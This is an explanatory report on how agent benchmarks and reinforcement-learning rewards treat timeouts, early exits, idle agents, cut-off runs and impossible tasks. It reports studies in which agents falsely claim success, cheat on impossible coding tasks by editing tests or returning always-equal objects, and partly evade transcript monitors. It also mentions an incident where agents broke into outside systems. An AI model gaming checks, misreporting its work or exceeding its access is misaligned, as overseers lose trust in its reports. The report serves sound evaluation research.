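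Since 11.8% of the graded timeouts pass, an automatic zero would lower scores, and weak agents would probably lose the most. Take an agent that passes 50 of 100 trials and times out in half of its 50 failures. If its timeouts pass at that rate, it had about 28 timeouts in all, three of them passes, so an automatic zero would lower its score from 50% to 47%. A weaker agent that passes 20 trials and times out in 64 of its 80 failures would fall from 20% to about 11%. (The second figure is probably too pessimistic, since a weak agent's timeouts may pass less often.)

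Over half of all failed trials ended in a timeout. The share varied by harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. It was 68% with Anthropic's Claude Code and 18% with Google's Gemini CLI, but the two harnesses ran different models, so the gap can't be attributed to the software alone. For the weakest combinations, such as the small model Qwen 3.5 9B with the benchmark's own harness, Terminus-2, timeouts far outnumbered wrong answers. Such an agent scores low mostly because it was still working when time ran out, so its score doesn't show what it would have produced with more time.

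### How far the limits move the score

The researchers reran several agents with up to 32 times the normal time limit. At the longest limit, few runs timed out except those of the small Qwen models. The agents solved more tasks with more time, but the gains eventually levelled off for every agent, and some tasks stayed unsolved even at the longest limit. GLM 5.1 solved a large share of the tasks in far less time than the others. GPT-5.4 also reached a high solve rate, but needed more tokens.

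With the extra time, some score gaps that had looked like differences in ability nearly disappeared. At the normal limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 percentage points higher with OpenAI's Codex harness than with Terminus-2. The longer limit closed that gap, and for GPT-5.4 mini it cut a 30-point gap to 5 points. Terminus-2 had scored lower mostly because it was slower, which matters to a user in a hurry but is weak evidence of which tasks the model can do.

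Memory limits matter too, though the evidence is weaker. Terminal-Bench 2.1 revised 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks, changing only the time or memory limits on three of them. One of the three, which involves cracking an archive's password, got more time and memory, and its average pass rate rose from 75.0% to 86.7%. The other two got only more memory, and their average pass rates rose from 15.0% to 18.3% and from 8.3% to 10.0%, changes small enough to be chance. Most of the overall improvement in version 2.1 came from other repairs, mainly to tests that had rejected valid solutions.

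The AI company Z.ai had earlier repaired the environments of all 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, for instance by installing a program whose absence crashed the agent. It reported that these repairs alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. A five-point leaderboard gap between two models may therefore mean very little if their testers used different setups. Anthropic, for example, allowed up to three times the stated resources when it produced its published Claude Opus 4.6 score.

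The revised benchmark sets each limit it changes to at least about 1.5 times what the reference solution and its tests need. This guarantees that the task can be finished within the limit, but an agent may need far more time because it has to explore and make mistakes first, while the reference solution already contains the answer. *PAST-Bench* raised the limit to 1,200 seconds for one system, Agent-Zero, because passing work to sub-agents often took it past 300 seconds. That let Agent-Zero finish, but it was no longer taking the same test as the other systems.

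Mind2Act World pauses the simulation while a model thinks, to avoid penalising slow models. An agent can spend a minute deciding how to catch a moving object, and the object stays where it is until the agent has decided. The score therefore measures whether the robot chose and carried out the right movements, but not whether it would have acted fast enough in a real kitchen.

Reporting which limit ended each run helps with all of this. *RestoreBench* (Mansutti, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) asks agents to repair failing simulations of power grids. It labels runs that use up their permitted changes (ten, for agents with tools) separately from runs that exceed 2,400 seconds. Neither counts as a success, but the labels show whether more time could have helped.

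### Out of time, or finished too soon

In two benchmarks from autumn 2026, agents failed to finish for opposite reasons. In Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, 518 of 660 unresolved runs (79%) were still going when the 90-minute limit stopped them, and another 124 (19%) were early exits. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested agents that help patients obtain care, for example by finding out which insurer will pay for a walker and then ordering it. Of 1,053 incomplete runs, 744 (71%) ended because the agent declared itself finished while required work remained, and only 219 reached the limit of 150 actions.

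The first set of figures accounts for only 660 of the 732 unresolved runs (the 17 models made 782 runs, and 50 succeeded). Timeouts are still the majority, with a true share between 71% and 81% depending on how the other 72 runs ended.

Different budgets probably explain much of the contrast. Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench tested its tasks on DeepSeek V4 Pro in 90-minute runs and adjusted them until they were hard enough. Most models then averaged over 70 minutes per run. In BABA-Bench, the models averaged between 46 and 127 steps, so many of them had plenty of actions left. BABA-Bench also uses a simulated clock, so waiting for a clinic to call back takes a single action, whereas a slow program on the command line uses up real minutes.

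The tasks also differ in how easily an agent can tell that work remains. An agent repairing software can see that a program still crashes. The agent helping the patient has to find out what is required by asking the right people, and it gets no warning if it misses a form it has never heard of. Two models could do the work once they knew what it was. When Vasudevan and colleagues gave them steps known to work, the share of runs that reached every required outcome without breaking a rule rose from 30% to 92% for one model and from 44% to 97% for the other.

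Within BABA-Bench, the choice of model clearly affects how often runs reach the 150-action limit. None of Gemini 3.7 Flash's 87 incomplete runs reached it, while 54% of Inkling's runs did. The choice of model is less likely to explain the difference between the benchmarks, because some models took part in both. MiniMax M3, for example, averaged the full 90 minutes on the command-line tasks but only 60 steps in BABA-Bench. The harnesses also differed, and no experiment has varied the task, budget and agent separately, so the size of each effect is unknown.

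A time limit can also hide early exits. If an agent would wrongly declare success after two hours, a benchmark with a 90-minute limit records a timeout instead. The longer Terminal-Bench runs fit this, since most timeouts disappeared but many tasks remained unsolved. The timed-out runs in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench were also not close to done, with an average reward between 0.10 and 0.35, depending on the model. Extra time would presumably turn some of them into successes and others into early exits.

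Early exits range from giving up to stopping just short of finishing the task. On the command-line tasks, the average reward for early exits was 0.11 for Kimi K2.6 and 0.51 for Kimi K2.7 Code. In 14 of the 124 early exits, the agent had earned at least 0.75. On one task, seven models stopped with a reward between 0.80 and 0.87 and about 20 minutes left. They had probably missed the same hidden requirement, and a final round of checking might have found it.

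### Scoring the declaration separately

A benchmark that scores only the final state gives an agent no credit for knowing when the work is done. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) adds a score for this. Its agents move through simulated houses, see only what is in front of them, and get no signal that an action has worked. Each must end by reporting the result, for example that it has turned on a lamp. The first score, W, is 1 if the world is in the required state at the end. The second, B, is 1 only if W is 1 and the agent also made a correct report before its steps ran out.

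The table gives results for four of the 20 models, as percentages of 1,000 episodes.

| Model | W | B | Most common fault in reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7 | 56.4 | False report, 24.6 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 40.4 | 37.1 | False report, 37.2 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9 | 17.4 | No report, 66.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2 | 21.1 | False report, 69.9 |

Doubao and InternVL reached the goal state equally often, but their B scores differ by 19.7 points. InternVL reached the goal in 399 episodes but never reported in 201 of them, mostly because it kept moving around the house. InternVL would look bad at household tasks if a benchmark measured only B, and its failure to stop would not show up if the benchmark measured only W.

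The gap between W and B can also mislead. Claude Sonnet 4's gap is only 4.1 points, but in most episodes it reported results it hadn't achieved. It rarely reached the goal, so it had few successes to lose by not reporting them. Readers also need the rate of false reports.

Chen and colleagues told agents when an object was out of reach or a path was blocked, to see whether they had been failing to report because they wasted their steps. Gemini's W and B both rose by about 13 points. InternVL ran into far fewer obstacles than before but failed to report just as often, so a shortage of steps wasn't the only cause of its failures.

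B creates the same bad incentive as the first example in this report. A false claim of success, an honest report of failure and no report at all each score 0. To maximize its score, an agent that is nearly out of steps should therefore claim success whatever it believes. In the ten models that the researchers examined closely, 65% to 88% of false claims of success came when the agent had made no measurable progress. The agents may habitually claim success to end the run, or they may really believe they succeeded, and the test results don't show which.

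False claims of completion are common outside simulated houses. In BABA-Bench, reviewers found 717 final summaries that clearly claimed completion, and 233 of them (32%) came from incomplete runs. Claude Opus 5's claims were right 88% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5's only 30%. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines 1,730 failed runs from τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents. The agent falsely implied success in 45% of the airline failures and 47% of the retail failures, but in only 3% of the telecom failures, 79% of which were honest failures. In telecom the agent guides a customer through fixing their own phone, so the customer can probably see that it still doesn't work. τ²-bench scores all these failures 0, whether or not the agent was honest.

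### How an idle agent passes

Grading the final state is also weak when the right outcome is no change. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a checklist for finding such faults and applies it to the original τ-bench. In τ-bench, an agent must follow a company's rules while it talks to a simulated customer and uses tools that change a database. The checker compares the final database with the expected one and, on some tasks, looks for required words in the agent's replies.

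In one τ-bench task, the customer asks to cancel a flight and get a refund. The correct result is an unchanged database, and the agent's reply doesn't have to contain any particular words. An agent therefore passes if it explains the rules and refuses the request, but also if it never replies. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6.0% of the retail tasks. One that printed all the data it could find scored slightly higher, at 40% and 9.6%, because the required words could be as simple as "4". τ-bench also reports the share of tasks an agent passes in every one of several attempts, and the agent that did nothing still scores 38% on the airline tasks by that measure.

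Some real agents have scored lower than the idle agent. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort passed 30% of 50 airline tasks and o3 passed 20%, while Claude Opus 4.1 passed 54%. If these were the same 50 tasks, the idle agent passed 19 and GPT-5 passed 15, so GPT-5 must have failed at least four tasks that the idle agent passed. It may have granted requests that it should have declined. That is a real fault, but an airline would still prefer GPT-5 to an agent that ignores its customers.

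It is unclear whether later versions have fixed this. *Think Before You Act* (2026), which ran τ²-bench in October 2026, says the benchmark still bases its scores on the final database and required communication. An idle agent can therefore still pass any task that requires neither a change nor a message. The 38% figure applies only to the original benchmark, though, and τ²-bench may contain fewer such tasks. An idle agent should be less likely to pass its telecom tasks, because a phone that starts out broken stays broken if the agent does nothing.

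Designers can keep an agent from getting credit for doing nothing by requiring it to tell the customer what it decided. They can also run an idle agent and publish its score next to the others. This baseline is just as useful for benchmarks that give partial credit, since a task that starts from a half-working project may award points for work that was there before the agent started.

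## Training agents on runs that did not finish

An agent trained with a rule for scoring unfinished runs may learn to quit early, stall, or submit work without evidence that it is correct.

### What a cut-off agent leaves behind

An agent that runs out of turns has usually edited files that a developer can test as they stand, unlike a model cut off halfway through a mathematics answer. Agents are also cut off for more varied reasons. An agent may reach a limit on turns, time, or the text it can hold in context, much of which is file contents and test results it didn't write. Its sandbox, the isolated computer it works on, may also break.

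An unfinished run gets one score for dozens of separate decisions. An agent might fix a bug by step 10 and then edit other files at random until it hits the limit. Rewarding the run also reinforces the random edits, and penalizing it also discourages the fix.

### Masking every cut-off run

Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) trained Qwen3-32B, using only reinforcement learning, on about 4,500 software-repair tasks from R2E-Gym. A patch (a set of edits) earned 1 if it passed the tests and 0 otherwise. A rule called compact filtering masked every run that reached the context limit, the step limit or a 20-minute time limit, even if its patch worked.

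Together AI gives two reasons for its filter, which lets only deliberate submissions earn a reward. First, an agent may stumble on a correct patch without knowing it, and rewarding that run reinforces the aimless steps along with the useful ones. With the filter, the agent has a reason to test its work before submitting. In a comparison on the smaller Qwen3-14B, the filter prevented or delayed a collapse in reward. Second, Together AI says the filter leads the agent to think less at each step and take more steps. Responses got shorter during training while runs got longer, but this evidence comes from training with the filter on, so something else may have caused the change.

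Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried the same rule in *SWE-Master*, and the reward fell until training collapsed. Early in training, about 20% of runs hit a limit, often because the agent kept writing and rerunning tests without submitting anything. The researchers graded the patches from those runs and found that 24.3% solved the task, so roughly 5% of all runs at that stage contained a working solution that the agent never submitted.

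Their replacement submits the agent's current patch automatically when a limit stops the run:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the agent submitted and the patch passes} \\ 0.5 & \text{if a limit stopped the run and the patch passes} \\ 0 & \text{if the patch fails} \end{cases}$$

After each step, the agent also sees how many turns remain. Training with this reward was stable, and the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, rose from 57.8% to 61.4%.

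The agent's last step shows how the rules differ. Both projects compare each run's reward with the average reward of the other runs on the same task. The table assumes that average is 0.5 and gives the expected advantage for a weak patch, with a 30% chance of passing, and a strong one, with an 80% chance.

| At the last step | Weak patch | Strong patch |
|---|---|---|
| Submit | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| Run out, scored 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
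| Run out, graded for full reward | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| Run out, graded for half reward | −0.35 | −0.1 |
| Run out, masked | 0 | 0 |

Under masking, an agent with a weak patch does better by running out of turns than by submitting. That could be useful if the agent judges its patches well, since running out then works like an abstention. But an agent that underrates its patches, as this one often did, can keep stalling without being corrected. With half reward, submitting is better for any patch that has some chance of passing. But the agent still has no reason to submit early, and after training, many of its test runs used 120 to 140 of their 150 turns.

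Song and colleagues attribute the different outcomes to the starting model and the data. DeepSWE began reinforcement learning without first fine-tuning on demonstrations, and it used the relatively simple R2E-Gym tasks. Song and colleagues' model had already learned from about 60,000 examples of long runs and then trained on more varied tasks. Their explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by varying either factor. They also replaced the mask and the reward together, so it's unclear from the comparison which change prevented the collapse.

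### Invalid runs and spent budgets

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, distinguish runs that were never valid attempts from runs that used up their budget. They trained Qwen3.5-4B with two versions of their rules. The first training run used 3,606 unchanged R2E-Gym tasks, and the second used 7,500 tasks from three collections, which they had checked and sometimes rewritten. Neither version of the rules masks cut-off runs.

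| Ending | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted, tests pass | 1 | 1 |
| Submitted, tests fail | 0 | 0 |
| Out of turns, total tokens, context or time | 0 | 0 |
| Malformed tool call | 0 | −1 |
| Submission without the exact command | 0 | −1 |
| Single response cut off midway | 0 | −1 |
| Repeated tool calls | 0 | Detector off |

The second version replaces the test result with −1 when a run ends invalidly. All other runs keep their graded score, which is 0 for an unfinished run. A working patch that the agent never submitted therefore scores 0 here, but would score 0.5 in SWE-Master.

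The argument for −1 is that a malformed tool call gives no evidence about whether the model can fix the bug, and a score of 0 would treat it the same as a real attempt that failed. An agent that runs out of turns has made a real attempt, so 0 is already an accurate score. Liu and colleagues write that a lower score would penalise exploration.

On tasks the model can't yet solve, the override can encourage running out of turns. If two of eight runs end in malformed calls and six run out of turns, every run gets an advantage of 0 without the override. With it, the malformed runs get −0.75 and the others get +0.25.

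The first run raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 47.4% to 62.0%, and the second reached 65.0%. The data and several other settings also changed between the runs, so the extra three points don't show that the −1 penalty helped. Invalid endings also came back despite the penalty. The second run dropped a task from training once all eight attempts in a group had solved it. On a sample of these dropped tasks from R2E-Gym, invalid endings rose from 3 in 1,200 attempts at step 350 to 28 at step 500. A 9-billion-parameter model trained in the same way did not show this rise.

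Better evidence supports ending a run as soon as the agent makes a malformed call. Agent software often repairs the call or returns a hint, and if the run then succeeds, training reinforces the malformed call too. On a practice set of 160 tasks, a public training recipe with this kind of leniency collapsed by epoch 11 (an epoch is roughly one pass through the set). A stricter version lasted until epoch 42. It ended a run with a score of 0 when the agent made a malformed call, repeated a call or used up its budget. Adding a check on the model's raw output prevented the collapse.

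Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem in *SynPlanResearch-R1* when training agents to answer questions by searching the web. They first responded to malformed calls with an error message and let the run continue. This worked reasonably well for Qwen3-8B, but Qwen3-4B often began to produce large numbers of malformed calls after about 40 training steps, which crashed the training. They now end a run immediately after a malformed call and penalise it.

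### Keeping masked runs in the average

In one experiment in *ScienceIDE*, Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B to repair scientific simulation code within 50 turns. Training collapsed when cut-off attempts were not masked. The table compares a training run that scored these attempts as failures with one that masked them but kept their rewards in the group average, which raises the advantages of the attempts that finish.

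| From start to end of training | No mask | Masked |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 0.34, up to 0.57, then 0.08 | 0.49 to 0.91 |
| Tokens per turn | 1,125 to 327 | 1,095 to 1,165 |
| Turns per run | 34.9 to 49.5 | 32.2 to 24.1 |
| Share of runs cut off | 29% to 39% | 29% to 2% |

Without the mask, cut-off runs got negative advantages whenever other runs in the group earned some reward. The loss weighted every token equally, so the longest runs counted most. The model learned to write less in each turn. Geng and colleagues explain that shorter turns made more runs reach the turn limit, which brought more penalties and shortened the turns further. By the end of training, the average run had about 16,000 tokens instead of 39,000, but a larger share of runs hit a limit.

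Each kind had only one run, and the two runs started from different rewards, so the exact gap means little, but the collapse to 0.08 is hard to dismiss as chance. Training with the mask raised a model's mean reward from 0.36 to 0.86 on 14 repair tasks kept out of training. However, the instructions named the faulty file and line and the kind of edit needed, which probably made the tasks easier to finish in time.

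Zeng and colleagues also mask runs that exceed their limits, about 10 to 15% of the total, and keep them in the average. But they give these runs a small negative reward, −α, while a wrong answer in the right format gets 0. Suppose six of eight runs answer wrongly and two run out of turns. With GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation, each wrong answer gets an advantage of about +0.58, however small α is. Training therefore makes the wrong answers more likely, even though the mask stops it from making the unfinished runs less likely.

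This matters because the same researchers found that agents trained by reinforcement learning often answer after too few searches. To address this, they first fine-tune the model on successful demonstrations that follow longer, randomly generated sequences of searches and page visits. Their benchmark gains can't show whether the small penalty for unfinished runs counteracts this fine-tuning.

A developer can also change the limit on a run and keep the scoring the same. In *Long-MDR*, Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a research agent with a short turn limit and raised it to 75 as the agent improved. A run with a 75-turn limit from the start did no better early on and then got worse. That run also relied on guidance from a stronger model throughout, while the main run used it only briefly, so the limit may not fully explain the difference.

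### The length-penalty trap

Developers who want faster agents sometimes subtract a penalty for every turn. Suppose the penalty is 0.5 times the share of a 100-turn budget that the agent uses, and success earns 1. Quitting after 2 turns costs 0.01. An attempt that uses n turns and succeeds with probability p earns on average

$$p - 0.5 \times \frac{n}{100}$$

A full attempt reduces the reward by 0.5, so quitting has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of success is below 0.49. Even a 40-turn attempt is better than quitting only if that chance is above 0.19. The agent therefore has the strongest incentive to give up on hard tasks, where it most needs practice.

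Liu and colleagues describe this problem and use their −1 reward partly to prevent it. An agent that ends its run with a cut-off response or a malformed call loses far more than it saves. But the −1 doesn't apply to every early exit. For example, an agent could use the correct command to submit an unchanged project after two turns and lose only 0.01.

Applying the penalty only to successful runs fixes this. A 100-turn attempt then earns 0.5p on average, which is never less than the 0 for quitting, and a fast success still earns more than a slow one. FrogNano, a coding agent that Liu and colleagues compare with their own, uses this type of penalty.

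In the paper's own experiments with length penalties, scores on SWE-bench Verified were good early in training but later collapsed. A model with a penalty on input tokens and turns reached 60.0% at update 250 but only 20.3% at update 350. When the penalty also covered output tokens, the score had fallen to 8.4% by update 500. Average scores over the matched checkpoints were 45.4% and 42.6% for the two penalties, compared with 51.9% without a penalty. These scores alone don't show whether the agents had learned to quit. An earlier configuration with a different length penalty reached 61.4% at update 500, so length penalties don't always cause a collapse.

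Geng and colleagues switched off the length penalty from *DAPO* for a related reason. Penalizing a failing sample for its length mainly teaches the model to fail sooner. In the one training run they checked, the penalty applied to 28% of the samples, and most of those had already failed.

### Rewarding progress instead of speed

Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, give agents credit for the part of a task they complete. They trained Qwen3.5 models on AppWorld, where agents carry out requests in simulated everyday apps. For example, a user may want the wake-up alarm moved earlier and the other alarms turned off. After each turn during training, a program reruns the checks that decide whether the task is complete. If Φₜ is the share of checks that pass after turn t, the turn earns

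$$r_t = 0.5\,(\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1})$$

Success adds another point at the end. The progress count includes only checks that fail at the start, so an idle agent earns nothing. An agent that passes two of three checks before it runs out of turns scores 0.33, one that reads the alarm list and falsely declares the job complete scores 0, and one that finishes the job scores 1.5.

This reward also gives no points for actions that make no overall progress. A query that changes nothing earns 0, and switching an alarm off and on again earns 0 in total. The reward doesn't penalise steps that change nothing, because an agent often has to look something up before it can act.

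The program then compares each turn by the reward still to come. Discounting that reward can favour a hasty attempt over a careful one, because a success counts for less the later it comes. With γ = 0.95, a success at turn 10 is worth 0.63 points when seen from the first turn, while one at turn 40 is worth 0.14. A 10-turn attempt with a 40% chance of success is therefore worth more than a careful 40-turn attempt with a 90% chance (0.25 against 0.12). Unlike a penalty per turn, discounting never makes giving up better than trying.

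Ma and colleagues found that discounting shortened the runs but also lowered success on hard tasks. All three model sizes did better without it. They also blame discounting for the poor results of GiGPO, another method they gave the same progress rewards. The table shows the percentage of AppWorld test tasks each method completed, averaged over three training runs. The apps in this test set also appeared in training.

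| Method | 4B | 9B | 35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, success only | 66.3 | 72.8 | 75.0 |
| GRPO plus final progress | 65.4 | 74.8 | 76.4 |
| GiGPO, discount 0.95 | 64.5 | 69.8 | 57.0 |
| ProCredit, no discount | 71.5 | 78.2 | 78.7 |

Crediting the turn that made the progress helped more than adding the final progress to the whole run's score, which made little difference. The method needs checks that work on a half-finished task, which AppWorld has but many tasks lack.

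Repetition needs a different rule, because an agent stuck in a loop neither gains nor loses progress. In the first *Arctic-SWE* training run, the program ended an attempt with a reward of 0 when the agent repeated the same tool call a second time without a successful edit in between. An agent could rerun its tests after each successful edit, but one that kept checking on a slow job might have its attempt ended. The second training run had no such rule, and no experiment isolates the rule's effect. Masking loops is riskier because the model then never learns that looping is bad, according to a warning that Liu and colleagues attribute to the AI company Nebius.

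### When the sandbox breaks

Scoring a run as 0 when its sandbox crashes penalizes the agent for a fault it may not have caused. Crashes that are equally likely whatever the agent does mostly add noise, but longer runs have more chances to crash, so scoring crashes as 0 adds another penalty for length. If a sandbox has a 1% chance of failing every ten minutes, a 10-minute run fails 1% of the time and a 90-minute run about 8.6%.

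Song and colleagues mask server errors and failures to start the sandbox, and also leave them out of the reward calculation. Startup failures are the safest to excuse because the agent hasn't done anything yet. Leaving them out of the reward makes sense because a crash at startup gives no information about how hard the task is. Geng and colleagues likewise separate infrastructure timeouts from runs that used up their turns or tokens.

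Failures during a run are harder to attribute to either the agent or the infrastructure. An agent can crash the sandbox by starting a computation that exhausts its memory, and masking every crash would leave that mistake unpenalized. DeepSWE's filter treats all timeouts alike, so the agent isn't penalized for a slow server or for wasting time. *Arctic-SWE* gives 0 to any run that exceeds its overall time limit, so an agent can get 0 because of a slow server.

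### Where the results conflict

Each of the three experiments on masking compared it with a different alternative.

| Experiment | Starting model | Alternative to masking | Which one collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together AI | Qwen3-14B | No filter, apparently with full reward for passing patches | The alternative |
| Song and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, fine-tuned on long runs | Half reward for passing patches | Masking |
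| Geng and colleagues | Qwen3.5-4B | Cut-offs scored as failures | The alternative |

All three results could be right, since masking a cut-off run may work better than giving it full reward or no reward, but worse than giving it half reward. The starting model could matter just as much. A model that already tests its work at length needs to be rewarded for submitting, while one that is new to the task may need training that doesn't reward accidental successes.

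The first *Arctic-SWE* run makes even the third result hard to generalise. It started from the same model as the collapsed *ScienceIDE* run and, like that run, scored cut-off attempts 0 without masking them and weighted every token equally. Yet it reached 62.0% and was still in the mid-to-high 50s at update 500. It allowed 100 turns instead of 50, so fewer attempts may have hit the limit, but the tasks and much of the training software also differed.

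The evidence on early exits is more consistent. On three sets of tasks, penalizing length led to shorter turns, shorter runs or a collapse in the test score. The evidence on stalling is mixed. Masking removes the penalty for reaching the limit. SWE-Master's training collapsed with masking, but in *ScienceIDE* the share of cut-off runs fell to 2%.

False submissions are the least studied of the three. In *Arctic-SWE*, a failed patch scores 0, the same as a run that exhausts its budget. In SWE-Master, a failed patch scores 0 whether the agent submits it or a limit stops the run. Under both rules, an agent near its limit loses no reward by submitting a patch that may be wrong. Masking makes a failed submission worse than running out of budget, but none of these experiments measured how often agents submitted patches despite evidence that they might be wrong. A test would need to use one model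 and one set of tasks, change only how cut-off runs are treated, and count failed submissions as well as successes.

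## Tasks that cannot be done and the value of an honest stop

Some tasks have no honest solution. A user may ask for records that never existed, or a set of tests may require a function to return two different results for the same input. The agent should then stop and explain the problem. But a scorer that checks only for completion gives this honest stop a 0, the same as any failure, and gives full credit to a faked solution that passes the check.

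Let q be the chance that a fake passes and earns 1 point, F the points it loses if the scorer catches it, and s the score for an honest stop. Faking pays when

$$q - (1-q)F > s \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q > \frac{s+F}{1+F}$$

If an honest stop earns nothing (s = 0) and a caught fake loses nothing (F = 0), any chance of a false pass makes faking the better choice. The condition has the same form as Chow's rule for guessing, so a designer can again choose between rewarding the stop and punishing the fake. But penalties work poorly against fakes that scorers rarely catch. If 95% of fakes pass and an honest stop earns nothing, F has to exceed 19 to make stopping the better choice.

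### Tests that contradict the instructions

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often models cheat to pass tests. It takes programming tasks from SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench and changes the tests so that no correct program can pass. A "one-off" version alters one expected result, and a "conflicting" version adds a test that contradicts an existing one. The prompt tells models to follow the written specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if the tests are wrong, so any pass counts as cheating.

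GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. When Claude models cheated, they mostly edited the tests. GPT-5 and o3 used more varied methods, such as returning an object that counts as equal to any text, or counting calls so that the same input gives a different result the second time.

Stricter instructions in the prompt cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, which are short problems, but only from 66% to 54% on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks.

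An explicit way to stop reduced cheating more there. In the main SWE-bench experiment, an agent got feedback after each failed submission and had to keep going for a fixed number of turns. In a variant, it could end the run at once by submitting a phrase that asked for human intervention. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Scores on the original, solvable tasks fell only slightly.

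The flag earned no points, so the formula can't explain its effect. An agent that only maximized its score would have ignored it. Perhaps the models cheated partly because the program kept reporting failure and gave them no accepted way to finish.

Zhong and colleagues also had two Claude models check the transcripts for cheating. These monitors caught 86 to 89% of the cheats on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42 to 65% on SWE-bench tasks. If a developer relied on them, a SWE-bench fake that passed the tests would go undetected 35 to 58% of the time. To deter it by penalty alone, the developer would have to set F above about 0.5 with the best monitoring and about 1.4 with the worst. An honest stop worth 0.6 points would deter it without any penalty.

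Newer models still cheat on impossible tasks. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Mythos Preview cheated 37.5% of the time on impossible coding problems, or 20.0% with a prompt that discouraged cheating. The older Claude Opus 4.6 cheated 45.0% of the time without that prompt and 37.5% with it. Such a prompt doesn't reliably help, though. On impossible computer-use tasks, it cut Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6's rate was higher with the prompt (31.6%) than without it (24.0%).

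### A channel for reporting the problem

*Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) tested a reporting tool on newer models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash, using nine programming problems with faulty checkers. These problems do have correct solutions, but the checkers may reject them, so an agent can do the work properly and still fail.

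She varied whether the models had a tool for reporting a defect to an independent authority and whether they were given a written policy against editing tests or hardcoding answers. Another condition added only one sentence against cheating to the prompt. Eight models attempted each problem five times under every condition, for 360 runs per condition.

| What the agent had | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
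| Neither | 23.6% |
| One sentence in the prompt | 16.9% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% |
| Policy | 9.7% |
| Reporting tool and policy | 5.3% |

With both the tool and the policy, six of the eight models stopped cheating entirely, and the two that still cheated were Gemini models. Agents used the tool in 16% of runs when they had it alone and in 26% when they also had the policy. The share of problems solved was 50.6% with neither and 52.5% with both, so agents didn't use the tool as an excuse to give up.

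The baseline of 23.6% overstates how often current models cheat. Gomez screened 14 models and dropped six that cheated in less than 8% of runs. She also counts any edit to the tests as cheating, even if the agent then submits a correct solution. That happened in 70 runs, over a third of all the cheating in the four main conditions. The prompts that came with the tool told agents that reporting was always better than gaming the tests, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the advice.

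Of the 154 reports, 153 named the real defect. But Gomez offered the tool only on defective problems, so the study can't show how often agents would report defects in sound ones. The agents also had no reward to gain by inventing defects.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies difficult tasks without a safe exit as a key driver of an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems. According to Gomez, OpenAI proposes to train with graders that reward agents for identifying broken tasks and stopping safely, which would raise s in the formula.

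### Benchmarks where stopping is the right answer

Some benchmarks give points for stopping. OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks on a desktop computer, includes 30 infeasible ones and gives agents an explicit action for declaring failure. An agent that declares failure every time scores only about 8%, but on a hard task, declaring failure can give an agent a better chance of scoring than attempting the task.

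The trade-off is the same as for unanswerable questions. Declaring failure earns u on average and trying earns (1 − u)c, where u is the chance that the task is infeasible and c is the agent's chance of completing it if it is feasible. If the benchmark also deducts D points for a false declaration, the agent should declare failure when

$$u > \frac{c+D}{1+c+D}$$

If c is 20% and a false declaration carries no deduction, an agent has enough reason to declare a task impossible when it is only 17% sure. With a deduction of 1 point, it should be about 55% sure. A benchmark that scores a false declaration as an ordinary failure therefore encourages weak agents to declare tasks impossible far too readily.

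The effect is largest where infeasible tasks are common and the feasible ones are hard. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) made tasks infeasible by removing the tools that every successful run had used. Agents were supposed to notice and reply with a stop signal. On average across four benchmarks, GPT-5.5 continued on 23.5% of the infeasible tasks and Qwen3.5-9B on 73.9%.

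For τ-bench, Cheng and colleagues used 165 original tasks and 107 infeasible ones. An agent that always stopped would get 107 of the 272 right, or 39%. GPT-5.5 completed 19.4% of the original tasks and stopped on 64.5% of the infeasible ones, which comes to 37% overall, and none of the other eight models did better. The researchers report the two rates separately, so readers can spot an agent that merely stops a lot, which a single percentage would hide.

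They also found false passes that involved no deliberate faking. Several models gave the expected answer even though the tools needed to find it were gone, which suggests they had learned the benchmark's answers beforehand.

*AgentAbstain* pairs its tasks so that an agent can't score well by always stopping. Each of its 263 pairs has one version the agent should carry out and one it should decline, and the agent scores only if it gets both right. An agent that always stops or never stops therefore scores 0. An agent that ignores the task and acts with probability r passes, on average, at most r(1 − r) of the pairs, which can't exceed 25%.

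The top two of 17 models had almost the same paired score, 59.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 59.4% for Claude Opus 4.7. Gemini correctly handled 90.5% of the tasks it should carry out and 65.4% of those it should decline, while Opus correctly handled 76.5% and 79.0%. The paired score doesn't show which kind of mistake an agent makes, which may matter a great deal to a user.

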